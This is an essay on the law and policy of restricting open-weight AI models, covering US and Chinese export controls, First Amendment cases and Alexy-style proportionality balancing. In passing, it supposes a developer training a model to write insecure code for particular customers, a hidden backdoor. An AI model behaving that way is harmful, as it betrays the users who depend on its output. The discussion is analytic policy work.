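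Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) disputes that open models are inherently less secure. Anyone can examine them, whereas only the developer's staff can see inside a closed model. Closed models' safeguards can also obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face found after its July break-in. But outside scrutiny has limits, because however much people test an open model, researchers cannot yet read its weights well enough to rule out a hidden behaviour.

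Brookings also compares Chinese models to electric cars. High American tariffs have kept Chinese cars out, leaving American drivers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese manufacturers took over markets elsewhere. Similarly, a ban on Chinese models could leave American firms paying more while the rest of the world builds on Qwen and Kimi. The comparison is persuasive about the economic harm of protectionism, but it has little bearing on a model that could help start an epidemic, because no one would permit such a model just for its low price.

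Some of the opposition to Chinese models is about trade. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, attributed China's approach partly to its usual strategy of aggressive exports. Truth on the Market replies that free models pose little threat to American developers if customers still want to pay for the best ones, and that if customers switch, the best ones were not worth the price. This answers the complaint about lost revenue but not the accusation that Chinese developers built their cheaper models by copying American ones.

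### Where a ban could take effect

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam argues that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. The reports from July and the way people use these models suggest four such chokepoints.

| Where officials could act | What they could achieve | What they would miss |
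|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Make the files harder to find | Existing downloads and foreign sites |
| Cloud companies | Deny rented computers to people who cannot buy their own | Foreign clouds and privately owned machines |
| American businesses | Keep the models out of products and government contracts | Secret use and altered models of unclear origin |
| Payments to Chinese developers | Reduce the income from American customers | Anyone who runs the weights without paying |

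Of these, the cloud is probably the most effective place to enforce restrictions on the largest models. Few people have enough hardware to run Kimi K3 at home, so an amateur would have to rent computers from a company that keeps records. For a small model that runs on a laptop, officials would have to rely on the hosting sites, but one person with a copy can supply many others.

Payments are becoming a more useful point of control. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot and Alibaba have begun to ask outside companies that run their models for a share of the revenue. If an American cloud company signs such an agreement, officials can find the contract and the bank transfer. But blocking the payments would punish the developer and leave the model available.

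Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. To investigate its break-in, Hugging Face used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia, an American company, had compressed. If a ban covered only the original file, a company could switch to a variant the same day. A ban on every descendant would reach American products whose customers, and perhaps some of their engineers, do not know where the model came from.

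Whether these measures are worth taking depends on their purpose. If the government fears that American companies will become dependent on Chinese suppliers, or that a model contains a hidden flaw, those companies are the right target and most will obey. If it fears attackers, a rule for businesses mostly burdens the wrong people. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns and child abuse images, although criminals break those laws. He is right that a ban can deter casual offenders, who would have to search in places that most people avoid. But child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, whereas a model banned only in the United States would stay on ordinary websites abroad. He recognises this problem and concludes that the United States needs China's cooperation.

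### What the government has done since

By the autumn, Washington had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported on 15 October that the US had put no Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. The response instead combined procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences. For example, Anthropic had made it harder for customers to extract its models' reasoning.

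On 16 November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been using through data centres in other countries (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026)). A control on chips takes effect before a model exists, so it does not raise the question of who has a right to publish or read the weights. It also slows the training of both harmless and dangerous models.

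Two days later Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they used Chinese models. Officials hoped the rule would discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Up to then, officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives had also begun an investigation and written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

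### The right to receive a foreign model

Moonshot could not challenge an American ban under the First Amendment, at least for what it publishes from China. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. That challenge would have to come from Americans, such as a researcher who wanted the weights or a company that hosted them.

Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, which also began with a publication from Beijing. A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold certain mail from abroad that officials considered communist propaganda, and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, an American who published pamphlets. He sued instead of returning the card, and in 1965 the Court struck down the law without a dissent.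 Justice Douglas wrote that having to return a card was likely to deter people, especially those in sensitive jobs, from asking for material the government had condemned.

A ban on downloading Kimi would go much further than the card requirement in *Lamont*, since people could not get the file by requesting it. But Lamont wanted to read a magazine, while most people who download Kimi want to run it, and *Lamont* would not help them if a court decided that weights are tools. The precedent would most help someone who studies the model's output. Webster notes that Chinese developers build some political discipline into their weights. A scholar of Chinese censorship who wants to examine that discipline has a claim close to Lamont's, and the claim is stronger the more the model resembles propaganda.

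*Lamont* also bears on the disclosure plan. The card in that case and a notice on a website both work by making people reluctant to admit what they use, without forbidding anything. But courts more readily accept rules that make businesses give customers plain facts, and Airbnb's customers may reasonably want to know which model handles their complaints. The government would do better to defend the rule as a way to inform customers than as a way to shame companies out of a lawful choice.

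The government would rely on the 2025 TikTok ruling, in which the Supreme Court deferred to the government's judgment about a Chinese threat. Much of that reasoning concerned the collection of personal data and does not apply to open weights, because an American company that runs Kimi on its own computers does not have to send Moonshot anything. It would apply to a chatbot that Moonshot hosted in China, or to an app that sent conversations there.

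The TikTok law also allowed the app to continue under a new owner. A sale of Moonshot would not affect copies of Kimi already on American machines, because their users control them. The remaining danger would be something the developer had trained into the model, such as a tendency to write insecure code for particular customers. That would be a serious ground for a ban, but officials would need evidence about the specific model. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis. They were also reviewing an act of Congress, which had considered the threat at length, and might defer less to an order that officials wrote in a few days.

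An older case helps the government more. In 1972 the Court let officials refuse a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. It accepted that the professors had an interest in hearing him, but asked only whether the government had a legitimate and genuine reason for keeping him out. The Court was lenient because the government has unusually broad power over immigration, so a court might not be as lenient about restrictions on a computer file.

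### Why Beijing allowed the releases

The Chinese government can stop a domestic company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for both openness and control. Webster thinks this reflected a tension the government had not resolved, and that people who took the speech as a full endorsement of open weights misread it.

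Openness has served China well so far. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that the country had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. A company that lacks the chips to serve users worldwide can let them run the model on their own hardware. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models. Foreign customers who distrust a Chinese online service may still accept a model they can inspect and run themselves. Inside China, government offices, banks and the army can use an open model offline on secret data without fearing that a foreign supplier will cut them off.

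Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the state already watches the platforms on which they would have to organise. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted biological weapons is more likely to end it. Chinese officials may also be counting on their country's models staying behind American ones. If a new danger appears in the United States first, Beijing has some months to block its own companies' next releases. This plan is reasonable for dangers that are obvious when they first appear, but it would fail if attackers learned to exploit an ability before either government noticed it, or if Chinese models caught up with American ones.

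### Proposals for a tiered system

Reuters, cited by Cheung and Wang, reported that by July China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Officials raised the idea of treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security offence.

Chinese legal scholars had been proposing a system with different rules for different models. Chen Bing of Nankai University set one out in May, at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court:

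1. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file a notice with regulators.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
3. Developers would normally not release core technology that affected national security, or would release it only within a tightly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that nobody could publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. The second criterion is very broad, since almost any good coding model can find some weaknesses. In August, Cheung and Wang wrote that scholars and state media were discussing the tiered system, and that the idea was gaining support but had not reached legislation.

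### The October draft

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the export of a large model's weights would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

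- at least 10²⁶ operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten for overall performance, specialised ability, use, safety, training efficiency or another measure.

The computing threshold is the same as in California's SB 1047 and the abandoned American rule. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that computing power. The parameter test would cover more models, because Chinese developers often build very large models that use only a small part of their network for each task. Kimi K3 and three others already exceeded its limit, and Alibaba planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

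The ranking test would be awkward for a developer to apply. A new model gets its ranking after people have tested and used it, but the developer would have to know before release whether the model needs a licence. Rankings also differ, and the draft does not say which one to use.

Training data could trigger controls as well. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a Chinese law firm's guide (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026), explains that the draft would prohibit exporting models trained on "core data" and restrict exporting those trained on "important data", even if the data never left China. The restriction on important data has exceptions, such as when anyone can lawfully obtain the data, or when important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets further safety conditions.

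The draft is surprisingly lenient on openness. Like the American rules, it excludes technology already public through open release or academic papers. For future open releases, the ministry promised automatic licences, which would let developers proceed almost as soon as they reported an export (ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026)). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reported that models above two trillion parameters would qualify for these licences. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an API, website or app because the ministry does not consider that an export, whereas the American order of June 2026 had treated foreign use of Anthropic's models as one.

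A company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers would generally need an ordinary licence, so the draft would be stricter about giving weights to one known customer than about publishing them for everyone. This makes little sense as a precaution against misuse, because a known customer is much easier to supervise. It makes more sense if the ministry mainly wants to stop foreign firms from acquiring valuable technology privately while Chinese models keep spreading. ChinaTalk also lists the controls on frontier models among those that seem intended mostly to protect intellectual property. The ministry itself emphasised keeping AI under human control and away from attackers, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

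The draft's hacking provisions are more plainly about safety. They would prohibit exporting AI technology that generates malicious code for attacking sensitive systems, and would require a licence for some technology that finds software vulnerabilities. This attempt to separate dual-use abilities by purpose may work for a specialised tool, but a general model that does both is hard to classify.

One part of the announcement took effect at once and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, stating the recipient, destination and intended use, until the new list is in force. An open release has no particular recipient, though ChinaTalk thinks a question on the form about exports without a contract may refer to such releases. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing,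 according to a state media account reported in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

### Balancing without a court

China's constitution provides for freedom of speech and of scientific research, but Chinese courts do not strike down government rules for violating it. A developer that disagrees with the ministry can therefore argue that openness is good for China, but not that the ministry must let it publish even if openness is bad for China.

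Chinese officials still weigh competing interests. The ministry said that it had consulted the main companies, kept the list narrow and chosen lighter procedures for less risky exports, and that it would remove technologies that were no longer advanced. Those steps resemble a European judge's search for a less intrusive measure. American officials trying to control open weights have so far produced nothing as detailed. China's government can also act before publication without first winning a lawsuit, which is useful when a release cannot be undone.

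The weakness is that nobody outside the government can make officials show that a restriction is necessary or that they have counted every interest. The promise of automatic licences depends on officials believing that open models help China. If they changed their minds, they could start refusing licences without justifying the change to a judge. An automatic licence resembles the American encryption rule of 2000, but that rule followed years of litigation. Bernstein could have gone back to court, whereas DeepSeek cannot make a comparable threat.

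Some interests may get no weight. A Chinese researcher might want to publish a model without political constraints, but a state that considers such a model dangerous will not count its absence as a loss. Foreign users are also poorly represented. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes the uncertainty for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. These companies could send comments to the ministry, but their interests count only as far as Beijing values their business or goodwill.

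Chinese publishers have no enforceable right to release weights, and none is contesting the state's power to restrict a release, which removes one kind of deadlock. The conflict between openness and security continues in meetings between ministries and companies, and sometimes inside a company. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish weights in full while its managers cared more about selling access. A final export list could settle the matter for a time, but with a vague ranking test and a ministry free to revise the list, developers might still have to guess what they may publish next year.

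Beijing can prevent the release of a Chinese model, but American readers have no rights against Beijing. Washington cannot prevent the release, and American courts might protect those readers if it tried to restrict their access. For the most dangerous models, each government therefore depends partly on what the other permits. MacCarthy suggested using the AI safety talks that the two countries were due to begin in September, and requiring safety tests for access to the American market. The testing requirement would put some pressure on Moonshot and Alibaba, which want a share of American hosting revenue, but very little on a developer content to give its weights away.

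## How rights-based rules and balancing tests handle the same release

Chinese officials can weigh the benefits of an open release against its dangers without answering anyone who claims a right to publish. American officials may have to answer such a claim in court, and European officials must show that a restriction is proportionate. Since the 1970s, legal philosophers have argued about whether rights should limit this weighing or be part of it. A court could reach opposite decisions about the same model depending on which view it takes.

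### Rights as trumps and as side constraints

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "political trumps held by individuals". If people have a right to do something, the government may not stop them merely because the public would be better off overall. Suppose a million people would each pay a cent to be rid of an irritating pamphlet. Together they would pay $10,000, which may be more than publication is worth to the author. If that total could justify a ban, the author's right would be useless, because governments rarely restrict people without expecting some gain.

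Robert Nozick made a related argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even a good one. A government that only wanted to minimize rights violations might punish an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several people. Nozick thought this was wrong. A developer could similarly argue that the state may not try to prevent strangers' crimes by silencing a company that has harmed nobody.

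Neither philosopher gives developers an unlimited right to publish weights. Dworkin accepted that the government may override a right to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe, and preventing a man-made epidemic meets both conditions. He also denied a general right to liberty. A city that makes a street one-way limits drivers' freedom without violating their rights. A developer would therefore have to explain why publishing weights is more like speaking than like driving.

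Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He also thought a community could forbid a risky activity if it compensated the people disadvantaged by the ban, such as an epileptic who may not drive. On that principle, a government that blocked a release would owe compensation to the researchers and hospitals that lost the use of the model.

### Greene's objection

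Jamal Greene, a law professor at Columbia, thinks American courts treat rights too much like trumps. *How Rights Went Right*, History News Network's review of his book *How Rights Went Wrong*, describes his argument that absolute rights push people into all-or-nothing conflicts. The Federalist Society's review, *Which Rights Are We Mediating*, explains that once a court recognises a right, the person claiming it wins almost automatically, whatever the facts and whoever else suffers, and loses just as automatically if the court finds no right. Greene wants judges to ask which other rights are at stake and how to accommodate them.

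Greene's account fits part of the dispute over code. In the New Jersey gun-file case, Judge Krause feared that treating code as speech would endanger laws against ransomware. That fear makes sense only if calling code speech nearly decides the outcome. But Eric Corley lost under intermediate scrutiny even though the DVD-unlocking program in his case counted as speech. Greene's criticism is strongest where a court would apply strict scrutiny or the rule against prior restraint, because recognizing a right nearly decides those cases.

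Greene would have American courts openly adopt proportionality. *Proportionality in the Age of Populism* replies that it may not be the best doctrine for the United States. One reason for doubt is that although proportionality makes a compromise easier to find, it cannot make both sides accept one. A losing publisher may be no happier to hear that the court considered its right and found it outweighed.

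### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that judges can balance rationally. His "Law of Balancing" (Alexy 2003, *On Balancing and Subsumption*) applies at the last stage of proportionality: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. A judge grades the harm on each side as light, moderate or serious, then compares the grades.

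He illustrates this with two decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In one, tobacco companies objected to having to print health warnings. The warnings burdened their business lightly and smoking seriously endangers health, so the companies clearly lost.

The other case concerned *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court had ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court regarded the damages as a serious burden on free expression. "Born murderer" was part of a running joke that gave various people mock birth names. The court thought it hurt the officer moderately at most, so the magazine did not have to pay for it. But "cripple" was a serious humiliation, and the court allowed damages for that.

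Alexy gives the grades the values 1, 2 and 4 and combines them in what he calls the weight formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

For a restriction on a model, let 1 stand for the freedom to publish and 2 for public safety. The letters then mean the following:

- I₁ is how seriously the restriction interferes with the freedom, and I₂ is how seriously safety would suffer without it. A model that adds little marginal risk therefore has a low I₂.
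- A₁ and A₂ are the abstract weights of the two principles, before anyone considers the facts. Alexy thinks, for example, that the right to life weighs more than a general freedom to act.
- R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. The value is 1 for an established assumption, 1/2 for a plausible one and 1/4 for one that is merely not evidently false.

The freedom prevails if W is greater than 1, and the restriction stands if W is less than 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate. Alexy includes reliability because a second rule requires a more certain factual basis for a more serious interference.

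### One release on the scale

Suppose a company is about to publish a model's weights. In tests, a retrained copy matched expert biologists at several steps in making a dangerous virus. Nobody has tested whether a novice using the model could complete the work in a laboratory, and no similar model is available to download. The legislature could ban publication, limit access to vetted researchers, or delay publication for a month of further tests.

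A ban would be a serious interference (4), vetted access a moderate one (2) and a month's delay a light one (1). An epidemic would be a serious harm (4). Assume that the two principles have equal abstract weight and that the interference with publishing is certain. The formula then reduces to

W = I₁ / (I₂ × R₂)

On the present evidence, the danger is plausible but not established, so R₂ is 1/2. For the ban, W is 4/(4 × 1/2), or 2, so the right to publish prevails. For vetted access, W is 2/(4 × 1/2), or 1, which is a stalemate. If a new study established that novices could succeed with the model's help, R₂ would rise to 1, W for vetted access would fall to 2/4, or 0.5, and that restriction would stand.

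| Restriction | Danger not evidently false (R₂ = 1/4) | Danger plausible (R₂ = 1/2) | Danger established (R₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (4) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Vetted access (2) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A month's delay (1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The columns differ only in the quality of the evidence, and that difference is enough to make the publisher lose where it would otherwise win. A government that wants to restrict the weights therefore has good reason to pay for better tests, as does a company confident that its model is safe.

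Even when the danger is established, a ban scores no lower than 1, which is a tie. On this scale, a state can justify vetted access by proving the danger, but it can justify a ban only if the court resolves ties in the state's favour.

### Who wins a tie?

Alexy leaves stalemates to the legislature. Germany's constitutional court upheld the country's ban on cannabis after finding the legislature's assumptions about the drug uncertain but maintainable. Alexy represents the case as 2/(4 × 1/2) = 1, the same calculation as for vetted access to the hypothetical model. He inferred the 2 from the outcome, reasoning that the court could not have upheld the ban if it had considered the interference more than moderate. The formula helped him explain the judgment, but it could not have helped the judges grade the interference.

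American courts are supposed to resolve ties the other way in free speech cases. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in a 2007 decision on election advertising that "the tie goes to the speaker, not the censor". A German and an American judge could therefore agree on every grade and fact about the model but disagree about whether the company may publish it.

A court can sometimes resolve a tie by deferring to the legislature. If a parliament had required vetted access and a court upheld the law as within parliament's discretion, the ruling would settle who had the power to decide. But when no legislature has made a choice, as with open weights in the United States, a judge who finds the two sides equal can defer only to the officials whose power is in dispute. The ruling may also be short-lived, because a better test or a rival's release can change the grades within months, so even a balancing court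 with a full record and a clear method can leave both sides unsure of their position.

### How much depends on the grades

The three grades are so coarse that calling a disabled man a "cripple" and starting an epidemic both count as serious harms and score 4. Alexy offers a finer scale that divides each grade into three, with values that double at each step from 1 to 256. Serious harms then range from 64 for the least serious to 256 for the most serious.

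With those values, a judge could grade the epidemic at 256. If the judge graded a ban on one company's file at 64, because the company could still publish its research and sell access to the model, a plausible danger would give 64/(256 × 1/2), or 0.5. The judge would then uphold the ban on the same facts under which it failed before. If the judge considered the ban as serious as the epidemic, the result would again be 2. The disagreement is now about how bad it is to forbid publication, which no laboratory test can settle.

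This is consistent with Alexy's own view that the real premises are judgements and the numbers only illustrate how they fit together. His formula is useful because a judge who applies it must state each judgement separately, so critics can find the one they reject, but it does not show that the result was inevitable.

The coarse scale also has an advantage over ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it caps harm at 4, so an official cannot overcome weak evidence by describing a worse disaster. In the hydrogen bomb case, which had no such cap, Judge Warren could make up for a small probability by pointing to an enormous harm.

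But the formula has no separate term for probability. Suppose excellent evidence shows that a release would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by one in a thousand. R₂ is 1 because the evidence is reliable, but a judge might grade the harm as serious because epidemics are serious, or as light because this one is so unlikely. Most disputes about dangerous models involve this kind of risk.

### Can anyone compare these interests?

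*Constitutional Law in the Age of Balancing* (1987), by the American law professor T. Alexander Aleinikoff, is the best-known critique of balancing in American constitutional law. Aleinikoff accepts that people can compare different goods, as they do when deciding whether to move to another city, but he objects that courts have no common scale for doing so. Even if a court knows that society greatly values fair procedures, and that giving welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their benefits costs $500 a case, it still can't tell from those two facts whether the hearing is worth the money. Judges usually announce which side wins without explaining the weights, so the balancing happens inside what he calls a "black box".

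Alexy answers that judges can compare how much a magazine's jokes and an officer's dignity each matter under the constitution, so they do not have to compare the two directly. The constitution gives them a shared point of view, and the grades serve as a scale. This works well when the difference is large, as with the tobacco warnings. It helps less when judges read the same constitution differently, as they often do in cases that reach a high court.

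The Greek constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis objected that proportionality only appears objective. Madhav Khosla, who replied to him in the same journal, summarises this charge in *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review*. Tsakyrakis also thought that the language of weighing hides the moral reasoning a court should do openly. For example, a ban on open models would raise the profits of companies that sell access to closed ones, and a judge who weighs everything might count those profits in favour of the ban. A judge who reasons about rights would ask whether a competitor's gain is a proper reason to stop someone from publishing.

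A court that applies the proportionality test carefully can avoid that mistake, because it must first identify a legitimate aim. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, argues more generally that the test promotes structured and transparent decisions even when people dispute the values involved. In her view, Canadian courts have made it a stable framework. The structure helps a reader see where a judge went wrong, but it is less useful when the evidence for the decisive grade is secret.

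### Whose safety and whose liberty?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised talk of balance in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*, a 2003 essay about the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He pointed out that a majority can make itself safer by reducing the liberty of a minority, and that this is a question of justice between people. Those who talked of balance spoke as if everyone were giving up some liberty to gain some safety. Waldron also wanted proof that a new restriction would make anyone safer, and warned that the state's added power is itself a danger.

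His point about minorities applies to open weights. A ban would affect most users of commercial chatbots very little, but it would hurt interpretability researchers, small firms that cannot pay for access, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. A total of harms and benefits would hide this difference, as would a grade of "moderate" for the public as a whole.

But a company that posts a hazardous model gains customers and reputation, while strangers who never agreed to the risk may catch the disease. Their claim to safety is more than a collective convenience, so a right should not automatically defeat it. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, later considered whether people need security before they can enjoy any rights. Tamar Meisels goes further in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*. She agrees that the image of balance is misleading, but argues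 that people accept government for the sake of safety, so safety is a precondition of liberty and the two cannot be weighed against each other.

Meisels's argument can't guide a decision about one model, because nearly every restriction makes somebody slightly safer and the argument would therefore support nearly all of them. But it does show that a theory of rights has to explain why the publisher's claim should prevail over a possible victim's.

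The image of balance can also misrepresent the facts. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, rejects both the image of scales and the idea of a trade-off between liberty and security. A restriction on models can reduce both liberty and security if it takes a tool from hospital security teams while attackers find a substitute. Michaelsen, writing about Australia's counter-terrorism laws, concludes that governments should have to pass a strict proportionality test instead of appealing loosely to balance. This test answers part of Waldron's objection because, before weighing anything, a court must ask whether the restriction works and whether a milder one would be enough.

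### The same release before an American judge

An American judge considering the hypothetical ban would first have to decide whether the model weights are speech. If they are not, the legislature needs only a rational reason to ban their publication, and fear of an epidemic is plainly one. The ban and the vetted-access rule would then both survive, even if the claim of danger were merely not evidently false. On that same assumption about the danger, the weight formula favored the publisher over the ban by 4 to 1.

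If the weights are speech, the company would argue that the ban is a prior restraint. Under that test, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It could not show this even with proof that the model helps novices, because any attack would still depend on what a novice did months later. The vetted-access rule would probably fail too, because it also stops the company from publishing to everyone. Under the formula, by contrast, that rule passed once the danger was established.

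The government might persuade the judge that the law targets what the model does, not any message. Under intermediate scrutiny, it would then have to show that the danger was real and that the restriction would materially reduce it. A ban would be vulnerable because it would also keep the weights from researchers who posed little danger, while vetted access would have a good chance of being upheld. These results are close to Alexy's because the judge is again weighing how serious the burden is and how good the evidence is.

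The judge's view of what weights are can therefore matter more than the evidence about the virus. Two judges who accepted the same tests, experts and estimate of the danger could reach opposite results because one sees weights as a tool and the other sees them as a text. Greene's criticism applies fully here.

The Supreme Court has also changed how grave and how near a danger must be to justify restricting speech. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders by asking whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified the restriction. Under that test, judges could uphold restrictions on speech that posed only a remote danger if the danger was great enough. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court held that a state may punish people for advocating crime only when they are inciting imminent lawless action and are likely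 to produce it.

The company that wants to publish the model is not advocating anything, so *Brandenburg* does not directly govern its case. But the change from *Dennis* to *Brandenburg* shows why many American lawyers distrust arguments based on the gravity of a possible harm. The Communist leaders in *Dennis* went to prison over a revolution that showed no sign of happening. However, a requirement of imminence suits a speaker facing an angry crowd much better than a file that someone might use in three years, because by the time the danger from a published model was imminent, restricting its publication would be useless.

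### Strict review and deference in Holder

A court can also announce a strict test and apply it leniently. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations for help. The United States had designated the party, a militant group, as a terrorist organization, and Congress had made such training a crime.

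The government argued that the law regulated conduct and needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny. According to Cole (2013), who argued the case for the project, the government did not claim that the law could survive anything stricter. The justices unanimously agreed with the project that the law, as applied to it, penalised speech for its content and had to meet a more demanding standard, but the project lost by six votes to three.

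Roberts (2010), in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, reasoned that a terrorist group could use peace talks to buy time for new attacks, and that outside help could free its resources for violence. He insisted that the government's expertise did not automatically override the Court's duty to protect rights, but he gave significant weight to Congress and the executive's view that even benign support strengthens terrorists. According to Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations*, deference was due "even absent an extensive record of concrete evidence".

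Justice Breyer, dissenting, answered that he saw no evidence that Congress had made any judgement about these particular activities. A commentary on his opinion, *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), adds that the State Department affidavit the majority repeatedly relied on did not specifically discuss training in peaceful dispute resolution either. Breyer would have allowed punishment for such speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would assist the group's terrorist acts. A developer who posted weights publicly would usually be safe under that rule, since it would have no particular attacker in mind.

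Alexy's formula might have protected the project better than strict scrutiny did. If the ban on training was a serious interference (4), terrorism a serious harm (4) and the link between them only plausible (1/2), the result is 2, and the project should have won. A judge could fairly call the interference moderate (2), because Americans remained free to speak independently in the group's favour. The result would then be 1, and a German court would have left the choice to the legislature. Either way, the judge would have had to put a value on the evidence, which Roberts avoided by deferring.

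Under *Holder*, the government could win a case over the hypothetical model even if weights are speech and the strictest ordinary test applies. Congress could find that such models help terrorists make biological weapons, and officials could support that finding with an affidavit about the tests. A judge who followed Roberts's reasoning might uphold a ban that the evidence only partly supported. The company could still invoke the rule against prior restraint, which is stricter.

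Aleinikoff had noticed the same deference in courts that openly balance. In a 1982 case about a man with a severe intellectual disability in a state hospital, the Supreme Court recognised his interest in freedom from physical restraint, weighed it against the demands of organised society, and told judges to defer to the hospital's professionals. Deference on security is thus a problem for both methods, because a court can defer both when it assesses the danger and when it decides whether an interest is compelling.

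### Weak evidence and permanent harm

Balancing handles uncertain evidence better, because a judge can match the restriction to what the government knows. In the table, a judge upholds a month's delay when the danger is only plausible, and vetted access once the danger is established. A staged release also matches restrictions to the evidence. Under the rule against prior restraint, evidence short of near certainty cannot justify a restriction, so a government with good but incomplete tests can restrict no more than one with no tests. If weights are not speech, the government has little legal reason to test at all.

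Both approaches have more trouble with irreversible harm. The balancing formula has no term for it, though a judge can treat a harm as more serious because it is irreversible. Warren gave irreversibility so much weight that it nearly decided the hydrogen bomb case. A better use of it is to justify short delays.

Officials could keep renewing a delay. Each month counts as a light interference, scored 1, and at 0.5 it passes every time. After a year the company has suffered something close to a ban, although no single decision received the scrutiny a ban would. A court should therefore grade the whole delay so far, not just the latest extension, and demand better evidence with each renewal. An American court would reach a similar result by applying the requirement that officials decide quickly and then justify their decision before a judge.

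### Many small risks

Neither method works well when a series of releases is dangerous but no single one is. Suppose each new model adds only a light harm (1), and the evidence for it is excellent. Vetted access then scores 2/1 = 2, and the publisher wins every time, even as the total risk grows. The rule against prior restraint works even worse, because the government could never show that one small increase would directly cause a catastrophe.

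Aleinikoff describes the difficulty as deciding whose interests to count. In the hospital case, the Court treated one patient as standing for all patients and one hospital for all hospitals. A judge could similarly add up the harm from every expected model and grade the total as serious. To be fair to both sides, the judge would also have to add up the burden on every developer and user who would lose access. If both totals are serious and the danger is established, the result is 1 again.

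A legislature is better placed to make this comparison than a judge deciding one company's case. It can hear from developers who have not yet finished their models, set a ceiling on the total risk and revise it later. This is a good argument for courts to defer to a statute that sets general limits, but it does not justify the same deference to an order against one company's release.

### Predictability and abuse

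Rights-based rules are supposed to tell people in advance what they may do. A newspaper that receives a leaked report can be fairly sure that no American judge will stop it from printing. The rule is also predictable for research papers, but developers of open models don't yet have that assurance because the courts have not settled whether model weights are speech.

A court could try to make balancing predictable by doing it once and turning the result into a rule, which scholars call definitional balancing. The court might hold, for example, that the state may always require vetted access for models that match expert virologists. Aleinikoff doubts that such rules last. The next developer will say that its model has better safeguards or greater medical value. The judge must then either balance again or apply the rule and possibly restrict a model whose benefits outweigh its risks.

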